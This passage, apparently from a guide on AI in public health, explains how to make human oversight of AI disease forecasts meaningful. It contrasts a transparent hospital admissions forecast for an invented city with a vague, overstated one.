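AI can also help agencies find outbreaks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published the results of an exploratory study in *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (August 2026). AI could bring together scattered information about outbreaks faster than people could by hand, but the centre considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance.

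Oversight can easily become a formality. In the study of 457 clinicians, trained humans made every decision, and the biased AI still made their diagnoses worse. According to research cited in *From model failure to system harm*, real oversight requires the knowledge to recognise an error, enough time and attention to look for one, the authority to overrule the AI, and a chance to do so before it is too late. An epidemiologist with ten minutes to approve forecasts for 50 hospitals may have the knowledge but lacks the other three.

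A forecast report can make oversight easier to verify by naming who checked the forecast and what they checked. For a hospital forecast, the most useful checks would be comparing the AI's figure for the current week with the hospitals' own count, looking for missing reports, and confirming that the stated assumptions match current policy.

### A good forecast statement and a bad one

The following statement is for the invented city with the surge ward.

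> **Hospital admissions forecast, issued Wednesday 13 January 2027**
>
> There is a 30% chance that more than 200 people, the most our hospitals can handle, will need admission for respiratory infections in the week ending 6 February. We open the surge ward when that chance is above 20%. Our central forecast is 180 admissions, up from 150 last week, with a 95% chance of between 125 and 260. We started from an AI forecast that gave an 18% chance of exceeding 200 and a range of 145 to 225. We widened the range because admissions are rising, and the AI has been overconfident at such times. Over the past two winters, its three-week ranges contained the outcome 46 times out of 52, but only 9 times out of 14 when admissions were rising. Its average error was 15% lower than if we had assumed no change. The forecast uses reports from all city hospitals up to 9 January and assumes that schools reopen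 on 18 January and that the city introduces no new restrictions. We will score it against the hospitals' admissions count as it stands on 20 February. We will withdraw these forecasts if three of the last eight one-week ranges miss; so far one has. Our duty epidemiologist compared the AI's figure for this week with the hospitals' own count and will answer questions at tomorrow's briefing. The public archive holds the original forecast and the model version.

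A department could instead have published this:

> Our advanced AI system analysed thousands of data points, including hospital records, travel patterns and wastewater samples. It predicts 180 admissions in the coming weeks, below the city's capacity of 200, so hospitals are likely to cope. This figure is somewhat uncertain, and a surge remains a distinct possibility if conditions change. The system is 95% accurate.

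Both statements use the same AI forecast, but an official who read only the second would probably leave the ward shut. "Likely to cope" is true, since the corrected forecast gives a 70% chance that hospitals will have enough capacity. But the phrase doesn't show that the 30% chance of a shortage is above the department's threshold for acting.

The second statement mentions uncertainty twice but gives no useful information about it. "Some uncertainty" is close to the wording that reduced trust in the experiments, and a hospital couldn't use it to decide whether to prepare for 190 patients or 260. "A distinct possibility if conditions change" would let the department claim it was right whatever happened. Nobody could score the forecast, because "the coming weeks" has no end date.

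The list of data sources makes the system sound thorough but is no evidence that it is accurate. The claim of 95% accuracy is wrong, because 95% is the probability that the AI attached to its ranges, not how often they contained the outcome. They contained it 88% of the time overall and 64% of the time when admissions were rising.

Members of the public may need only the first two paragraphs of the good statement and a graph, with a link to the rest. They should see the same 30% as the officials, because adjusting the number to encourage caution would give people reason to doubt the next forecast.

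Experts could still dispute the good statement. The decision to open the ward depends on the correction from 18% to 30%, and 14 forecasts from two winters are weak evidence for it. Another epidemiologist might widen the range less and keep the ward shut. But the statement includes the original forecast, the record and the threshold, so that epidemiologist would have enough information to argue for that before the department has to decide.
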